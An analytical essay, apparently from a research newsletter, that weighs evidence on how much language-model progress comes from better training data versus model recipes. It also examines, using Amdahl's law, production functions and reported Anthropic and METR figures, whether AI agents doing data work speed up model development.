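Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training recipe, by which they mean algorithms and data together. They estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

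e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The three generations give quite different values of k, so the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

Nothing in this calculation separates algorithms from data. If b is the sum of an algorithm part and a data part, the yearly gain is

e^(Δb_algorithm / k) × e^(Δb_data / k)

and the formula fits equally well however one divides the 0.297. An equal division would give each part a gain of about 2.4. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave out distilled models, which benefit from compute spent on their teachers, but every other improvement in data counts towards the 6.

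An older estimate probably includes less of the progress from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. It measured performance by how well models predicted two fixed collections of text. Training on a dataset full of worked mathematics could raise a model's exam scores without improving those predictions.

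### The argument that most of it is data progress

In August 2025, one AI researcher argued that forecasters should count data separately instead of attributing everything that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. On this view, few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect on their own, and the most important ones, midtraining and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, both depend on suitable data. Qwen3, a newer family of models, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which the researcher attributed mainly to training data that is much closer to what benchmarks test. The researcher also pointed to the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each and apparently came mostly from AI laboratories.

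The comparison with Llama 2 overstates the effect of better data because Qwen3's dataset is also larger. Training on more text takes more compute, so part of the improvement comes from compute. The researcher acknowledged relying on experience rather than detailed evidence and proposed testing each combination of old and new methods and datasets.

Some readers replied that it makes no difference whether progress is credited to data, since it is still progress. A company can identify a valuable skill that its model lacks, build the data to teach it and train the next model, and agents are starting to automate those steps. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects progress from data to count for less. But the share of progress that comes from data still matters for estimating what automated data work could add.

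Another objection is that data and algorithms may be inseparable. In post-training on automatically checked problems, the problems are of little use without a training method that can learn from them, and vice versa, so there may be no single answer to which contributed more. Pretraining is easier to study because a team can train almost any model on almost any text.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

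In September 2026, a small team published an experiment similar to the one proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which is filtered from crawls of the whole web using a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

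The team trained combinations of these recipes and datasets with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each budget. It tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. To calculate a gain, it found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the score of an older one.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year | Range for the yearly gain |
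|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The ranges cover one standard deviation on either side. The "about 15" is 1.57 multiplied by itself six times.

The yearly figures for recipes and datasets are the sixth roots of their six-year totals: 3.7^(1/6) ≈ 1.24 and 12.0^(1/6) ≈ 1.51. Multiplying these separate gains would give 1.24 × 1.51 ≈ 1.87 a year, or about 44 over six years. The team instead measured the combined gain by comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, and got a third of that six-year figure. Much of the gain from new data therefore overlaps with the gain from new recipes.

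The team nevertheless describes the effects of recipe and dataset as mostly independent. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But those scores all come from one compute budget, with one run for each combination. The improved models match the 2019 score with much less compute, and some of the improvements may help less at those smaller budgets.

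The team's headline figure is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Since gains multiply, it makes more sense to compare their logarithms:

log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 0.655

Data's share is therefore about 65%, nearly twice that of model recipes. The overlap makes this figure uncertain. If the team measured each gain from the 2019 pair, new data gives a gain of 12.0 when added before the new recipe, but only 15 / 3.7 ≈ 4 when added after it. On a log scale, data's share of the combined gain of 15 is then between about 52% and 92%, so data contributes more than the recipe in either order, though only slightly more when added second.

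The gain of 12.0 mostly reflects what the text contains, and the amount of text probably had little to do with it. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train on about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText would not have run out. In a much larger run, OpenWebText would run out and fall further behind for that reason alone.

The result is the best evidence for a large data share, but the test favours data in some ways. A classifier that selects text for its effect on performance may pick text that happens to suit benchmarks, as Nait Saada and colleagues found with quality filters. The choice of dataset also matters. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because some of those sources, such as research papers and legal opinions, don't help much with OLMES questions.

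The experiment may also understate the value of model recipes, as the team points out. Many changes to model design matter because they let developers use more compute, by keeping long runs stable or making it practical to spread a model over thousands of chips. These changes add little to a 10¹⁹ FLOP run that would have worked without them.

### Estimates that give data a smaller share

Gundlach and colleagues looked at a longer period and found a much larger role for model design. They tried to account, one change at a time, for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated between 2012 and 2023. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters, removed modern components and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped, as in the 2026 experiment. Together they gave a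 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the individual gains would predict 21.7-fold.

The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, and extrapolating it to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold gain. A later correction to the balance between model size and amount of data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted multiplied it by another 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold.

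That leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000, which could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or errors in the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets themselves. They judge from published comparisons that better data contributed a factor of 3 or less, though DCLM's developers claim a gain of 10 for their dataset. Revising the analysis roughly doubled the unexplained factor, which was 3.2 in an earlier version of the paper.

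Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treats data as a separate category. His other categories are learning algorithms, ways of handling longer inputs, optimisations for particular hardware, and changes such as training on human preferences that have no sensible efficiency figure. He estimates that learning algorithms have gained less than a factor of 10 since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the later correction to model size. He also argues that trend estimates can mislead. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at today's scale than it was in 2018, a trend measured across those years will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody has changed them.

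As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matched it for $73. He suggests that this factor of about 600 might consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data)

Byrnes's factor of 8 is a guess, chosen so that the factors multiply to the needed total. He says he has never trained a language model, and he offers the whole breakdown only as one that would fit.

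*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, reports that Gopher, a model family from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data designed to resemble benchmarks, and no algorithm described in Gopher's paper obviously explains the difference. Better filtering of Gopher's web text may explain it, but nobody has isolated the effect of that filtering.

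The table shows, on a log scale, how much of the gain each estimate leaves for data to explain. The figure for Gundlach and colleagues assumes that data explains the entire unexplained factor of 6.5. The figure for Byrnes compares only data and learning algorithms.

| Estimate | Period | Yardstick | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, starting from LSTMs | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | Up to 19% |
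| Gundlach and colleagues, starting from early Transformers | 2017–2023 | Predicting text | Up to 45% |
| Byrnes, guess for nanochat | 2019–2026 | CORE benchmarks | 56% |
| Seven recipes and seven datasets | 2019–2025 | OLMES benchmarks | 65% |

Much of the disagreement comes from when each estimate starts. The Transformer is the largest source of progress in any period that includes its arrival, but an experiment that starts from GPT-2 leaves it out because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The choice of measure also matters, because developers design recent datasets to improve the abilities that benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by the lead author on both trend estimates, also says that most software progress may come from data quality. The later starting point is more useful for forecasting the next few years because the switch to Transformers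 can't happen again, though another change of that size would again reduce data's share.

### Whether gains from data last at scale

All of these comparisons used small models or relied on extrapolation. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining at the frontier, which is 50 million times the largest budget in the 2026 experiment. Over that range, a tiny difference in how quickly error falls can change a gain completely. Suppose error falls with compute as a × C^(−γ) on the old data and b × C^(−γ′) on the new. The compute-equivalent gain of the new data is then

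f(C) = (a/b)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

If γ is 0.100, the gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP falls to 4.7 at the frontier when γ′ is 0.095 and grows to 28 when γ′ is 0.105. The 2026 experiment covers too narrow a range of budgets to distinguish between these cases reliably.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that datasets do differ in these exponents. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of Common Crawl. Some versions had been filtered, and others had been rewritten by a language model. The error curves often crossed, so the best dataset for a small model was not always the best for a large one. Mixing rewritten and natural text worked better than either alone, but the best proportion changed with compute.

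Which dataset was best depended on whether compute, text or model size was the limit. At Llama 3.1's compute budget, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. A team that tests every dataset with the same model size could therefore pick the wrong one.

The very large gains that Ardalani and colleagues report warrant more caution. Removing exact duplicates kept 83% of the text and supposedly cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. The strictest removal of near-copies supposedly needed a tenth of the compute of exact deduplication. Together these imply a 1,000-fold gain over no deduplication, but the reported figure is 300-fold. The comparisons come from fitted curves that extend to 10³⁵ FLOP, while even their largest model trained on their largest amount of text would use only about 10²² FLOP. The crossing curves are good evidence that small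 tests can mislead, but the estimated gains at the frontier are little more than guesses.

Strict filtering should lose value as compute budgets grow. A filter leaves less data, so a larger training run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this for models that match pictures with captions. On the smallest budget, keeping the best 10% to 20% of the pool gave the best model, and keeping 40% gave the worst. On a budget 20 times as large, the order reversed.

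Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, training for up to ten passes on strictly filtered text could beat a single pass through a less filtered collection ten times the size. A developer that has already trained once on its best text therefore doesn't have to loosen the filter immediately.

### When no filter is the best filter

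Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is unlimited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. The filters included Gopher's filter for repetitive text and the full DCLM pipeline. The researchers trained models of different sizes, with up to hundreds of passes through the text, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

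A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw sample than on text from any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens in total. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample started behind but eventually beat all five filters. Learning spam uses some of a small model's limited capacity, leaving less for useful text. A large model can learn both, and it can keep learning from the raw sample after it has learned what it can from the filtered text.

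An experiment with junk data supports this explanation. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words in extra web pages and added those pages to the sample. The shuffled pages made the small model worse. With enough training, they made the model with 330 million parameters better, except at the largest amount of junk, where the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". But enough pages saying that the capital of France is Copenhagen would teach a model the wrong answer. In a small search of web pages on four academic subjects, pages supporting the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

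The larger the pool of data, the more compute it takes for training on raw text to give better results than training on filtered text. Models with 1 billion parameters did better on raw text than on RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps 13% of it, after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. This took about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a public pool of 240 trillion tokens and project that raw text would give better results at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the estimated compute of a frontier training run.

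They made the projection in two ways, which agree on compute but imply very different models. Training compute is approximately

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on the pool about 40 times, while limiting training to four passes would imply about 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool tested was 24,000 times smaller than the real one, and small random samples contain fewer duplicates. The experiments covered only standard Transformers, without synthetic data or post-training. Junk data might do more harm to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

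Frontier developers still have reason to filter despite this result, because the best filter depends on how much compute and text they have. Strict selection works best when compute is scarce and text is plentiful, as in the 2026 experiment. As the budget grows, developers can first repeat the selected text and then loosen the filter, and training on everything is best only when compute is almost unlimited. Frontier developers are between these extremes. They train on far more text per parameter than would make the best use of training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and so they run out of good text sooner. The gain from choosing web text carefully is therefore probably smaller for them than for a model trained on 10¹⁹ FLOP, but still worth having.

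The argument about filters doesn't apply to new expert examples, practice problems, or other data that teaches a model something absent from the web, because such data adds information instead of removing it.

### Data progress by people and by agents

People produced the data gain of 12.0 by choosing the crawls, improving text extraction and designing the filters, even where a classifier did the scoring. The figure is evidence of how much data can matter, but not of how much faster data will improve if agents do the work.

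Data's share does limit what agents could add. If data contributes a share s of the yearly gain on a log scale, and agents make data improve x times as fast, algorithmic progress as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 + s × (x − 1)

Doubling the rate of data progress would speed up overall algorithmic progress by 65% if data's share of that progress, s, is 0.65, and by 19% if s is 0.19. These figures assume that model recipes keep improving at the same rate and that the gains don't overlap, so the real effect would probably be smaller. They also don't show whether agents can double the rate of data progress, which depends partly on research labour and on the compute available for experiments.

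Agents could plausibly contribute, because many past improvements to pretraining data came from filtering the text in a new way, training a small model on it and checking the scores, and agents can already do each of those steps. The strongest result so far is from *ASI-Evolve*, in which agents designed cleaning rules that beat DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on models trained with about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. However, that improvement is measured in benchmark points, so it is not directly comparable with the gain of 12.0.

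However, people may already have made the easiest gains. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment are selections from Common Crawl, and choosing from a fixed collection can improve a model only so much. Agents that started from ClimbMix, which people had already curated well, found no rule that reliably beat a random sample in a larger model. Synthetic data could remove the limit of a fixed collection, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also left out the expert examples and reinforcement learning problems behind much recent progress, so data's share of post-training gains remains unmeasured.

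A team could measure what agents contribute by adding two datasets to the same experiment, one built by agents and one by experienced curators, both from the same crawl. Comparing them at several compute budgets would also show whether any advantage grew or shrank with scale.

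## Whether faster data work makes model development faster

An agent that cleans a dataset overnight speeds up a model's release only if the project was waiting for that dataset. AI labs have published many figures on how much faster their staff work, but very few on how long a model takes to build.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when they speed up only one part of it. If a task takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

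1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a project that lasts 100 days, 40 of them spent on data work, and suppose agents make the data work five times faster. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The 40 days shrink to 8, the other 60 stay the same, and the project takes 68 days:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47

If data work took no time, the project would still last 60 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100/60, or about 1.67. The first fivefold improvement in data work saves 32 days, and a second would save only another 6.4.

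The formula assumes that the team does one thing after another. In practice, some data work happens during training, as when the Olmo 3 team developed its midtraining data during pretraining. If 20 of the 40 days of data work overlap with training, the project initially takes 80 days. Making the data work five times faster then shortens the project to 64 days, a speed-up of only 1.25.

Agents still make analytical mistakes that look like good results, and the time spent checking for them also reduces the gain. Suppose all the data work is back on the critical path, and checking it takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand. The 40 days of data work become 8 days of agent work and 10 days of checking, so the project takes 78 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.28 times.

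### How much of a project is data work

People who expect a large speed-up often cite the claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. A common source is a 2016 survey of about 80 data scientists by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling and cleaning. It gave figures of 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it. The survey reported what respondents spent the most time doing, so the 60% may be the share of people who named cleaning as their biggest task, not the share of their hours. In a larger 2020 survey by Anaconda, which distributes data science software, respondents reported spending 45% of their working time loading and cleaning data, including 26% on cleaning alone.

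By Amdahl's law, faster data work can speed up a whole project by a factor of at most 1.35 if data work is 26% of the project, and almost 5 if it is 79%.

Neither survey describes an AI laboratory very well. The respondents mostly work on separate business questions, each with its own messy tables, while a laboratory builds a few very large datasets and reuses them. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, software does most of the cleaning, and people spend their time choosing filters, testing sources and interpreting scores. But laboratories also do data work that the surveys hardly cover, such as writing problems for reinforcement learning. Data work could be a minor part of a project or most of it, depending on whether one counts writing these problems and the small training runs that test each source.

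No laboratory seems to publish the share of time it spends on data work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that companies could report, including how researchers divide their time. Until someone reports that share, the 40% in the example is a guess.

### Experiments need compute as well as labour

Amdahl's law treats the other 60 days as fixed, but a large part of them may be experiments, and the team can do something about those. It can run fewer, make them smaller or buy more chips. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. A common choice is the constant-elasticity form:

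Y = (a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is labour (by people or agents), K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. Y, L and K are measured relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is zero, extra labour doesn't raise output without extra compute. The higher σ is, the more a team can make up for a shortage of compute with extra labour.

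With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82 times the output. This is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, so an elasticity of 0.5 implies that compute limits research just as the untouched 60 days limited the project.

Other elasticities give quite different results, particularly when labour becomes extremely cheap:

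| Elasticity | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the gain from tenfold labour by less than half but raises the ceiling eightfold. People can therefore agree fairly closely about today's agents and still expect very different results from full automation.

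In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. The first gave an elasticity above 1, meaning that compute and labour were substitutes. The second accounted for the growing size of the best models, which makes full-scale experiments more expensive each year, and gave an elasticity below 1, meaning that the two were complements. Which estimate applies depends on whether a useful experiment has to be as large as the model it is meant to improve.

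Ardalani and colleagues found that the best dataset for a small model is often not the best for a large one, so agents have to run some tests on large models. If results from small proxy models carried over perfectly, agents could test thousands of datasets on a modest number of chips, because a small model takes little compute to train.

Automating data work speeds up model development much less when each test takes a long time. A search with Weco's AutoData tested 200 data policies at about ten minutes each, or 33 hours in all. Suppose a person would need an hour to write each policy and an agent needs one minute. Working one policy at a time, the person would finish in 233 hours and the agent in 37, which is 6.4 times faster. If each test took ten hours, the person would need 2,200 hours and the agent 2,003. The agent would save the same amount of labour, but the search would be only 1.1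 times faster.

Those who expect a high elasticity reply that good researchers get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs that are clearly failing. Agents could do the same for every run, including those nobody has time to watch. This is plausible for badly planned experiments, but some questions can only be answered by training a large model and waiting. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay that includes internal company figures, says that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. That is closer to the low-elasticity view, although the essay as a whole predicts further acceleration.

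### What laboratories report about data work

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools being studied, because it has published more about its own staff than other laboratories have. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* lists data science, which meant having Claude analyse datasets and draw charts, separately from debugging and writing new features. It was among the less frequent daily uses, whereas 55% of staff used Claude every day for debugging and 42% for understanding existing code. Anthropic thinks this is because data science is a less common task overall. If so, the average employee at a laboratory spends less time on the analytical part of data work than the surveys of data scientists suggest. However, the category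 doesn't cover building a training set, and a small team that does little else might not show up in a survey of the whole company.

Staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. In almost every category of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude, usually because they had to repair its code or work out what it had done. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply, so the 50% estimate may be too high for August 2025. The estimate is certainly out of date, because the best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

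The later essay gives much higher figures. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

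In one test described in the essay, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test is useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns against reading the results as real gains in training speed. The starting code has a lot of room for improvement, and the test doesn't include deciding what to train.

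In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at level 4, it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at level 3 or higher for more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

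To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the main weaknesses, which are that there is no standard method and that an AI system is rating work done by AI.

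The headline figure covers all research and development, so it can't show how much of the data preparation Claude leads. It also doesn't measure time. A task can move from level 3 to level 4 and take just as long if the person who used to direct it now waits for the agent to finish and then reads the result.

OpenAI's public statements provide less evidence. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that in early September OpenAI posted an update on automating its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that OpenAI reports strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That target doesn't show how much sooner a model gets finished.

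### Faster staff and faster progress

Individual productivity could rise a great deal while a company's overall pace hardly changes. Anthropic describes this happening internally in *When AI builds itself*. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that, with AI coding tools, coding activity grew more than software releases did.

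Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the progress of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave it access to scores for unreleased models, compute records and staff surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up model development, although it covers a single company and all kinds of research, not just data work.

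METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

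The speed-up in benchmark progress is much smaller than the increase in code or the gains that staff estimated for themselves:

| Measure | Who produced the number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Company records | 8 times |
| Output with the best internal model, October 2026 | Staff estimates in informal polls | About 12 times |
| Output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Staff estimates | 4 times |
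| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |

The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the October poll describes models that had little time to affect the benchmark trend. METR treated the figure of 12 as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people answered quickly and that one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

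METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. AI still helped mostly by assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### What a doubling implies about compute

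The METR figures allow a rough test of the production function, because the index also rises when developers use more compute. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from research, and compute kept growing at the same rate. This split is an assumption, not a METR finding. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72, which raised the research half from 0.5 to 1.22, a factor of 2.4.

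That is more than a production function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 allows, because its output can at most double without extra compute for experiments. Either labour has a weight above one half, or the elasticity is higher, or Anthropic also expanded its experiments. But at the low end of METR's interval, where progress rose to 1.5, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.8. Reaching that factor takes nine times the labour with an elasticity of 0.5, and a little over three times with an elasticity of 1. Staff polls range from 4 to 12, which is too wide to choose between these two cases.

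METR saw no sign that limits on training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. If that is right, the strict view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips looks wrong for now. However, METR does not have much confidence in its assessment, and its opinion of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

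Readers can't check it either. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Earlier in 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already pointed out in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

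### Doubts about the doubling

Anthropic's own estimates were lower until recently. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it covered newer models that Anthropic had not released.

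A few new models can considerably change a slope measured over only a year. If only the public models are counted, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

If progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, some of the doubling is a return to normal. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. An acceleration in Anthropic's index could therefore be partly an acceleration in coding.

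Whether the pace of progress has doubled also has practical consequences for Anthropic. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold, which is met if capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

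Her reading is reasonable if one accepts METR's central estimate, but the interval starts at 1.5, so it doesn't establish a doubling. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier period, whereas METR mainly compares it with March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is similarly cautious about an earlier date, concluding that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

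For data work, the larger difficulty is that the benchmark trend measures progress per year, not how long a model takes to develop. A laboratory can double its yearly progress by releasing better models at the same intervals. It can also speed up without automated data work. METR looked at measures of data efficiency, among many others, but most of its evidence remains secret, so people outside the company cannot tell whether better datasets caused half of the acceleration or hardly any.

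### Better experiments and work nobody would have done

Amdahl's law describes how long a project takes when some parts get faster but the work stays the same. Faster analysis can also change what work researchers do. A researcher who can get an answer in ten minutes instead of a day will ask more questions, and may find out that an experiment is pointless before running it.

Suppose a team has enough chips for 20 data experiments a month, and two of them lead to an improvement. If better analysis of earlier results raises that to three, the team makes 50% more progress on the same chips. In the production function, this is as good as having 50% more compute. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output rises to

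1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1.5) ≈ 2.61

instead of 1.82, and the ceiling moves from 2 to 3. Improving the choice of experiments is therefore worth more than making analysis faster still, because it relieves the input that is in short supply.

Some evidence suggests that models can help researchers choose their next step. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off course, for example while trying to find out why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than what the researcher had done 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

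Anthropic had chosen moments when the person made a mistake, which made the person's next step easier to improve on. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview too, its suggestions would be better in roughly 42% of cases. A researcher who always followed them would do slightly worse than without them. A researcher who could tell which suggestions were better would benefit, but this takes the same judgement as choosing a good experiment.

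Agents have achieved more when people defined the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents devised all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, the same weakness small tests have in data selection.

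AI also allows work that would otherwise never have happened. In the 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was of this kind. Some of it was directly relevant to building models. The pretraining team used Claude Code mostly to add features, and much of that work involved running extra experiments. Much of the rest was useful but not essential, such as interactive dashboards for looking at data, documentation and small repairs to old code.

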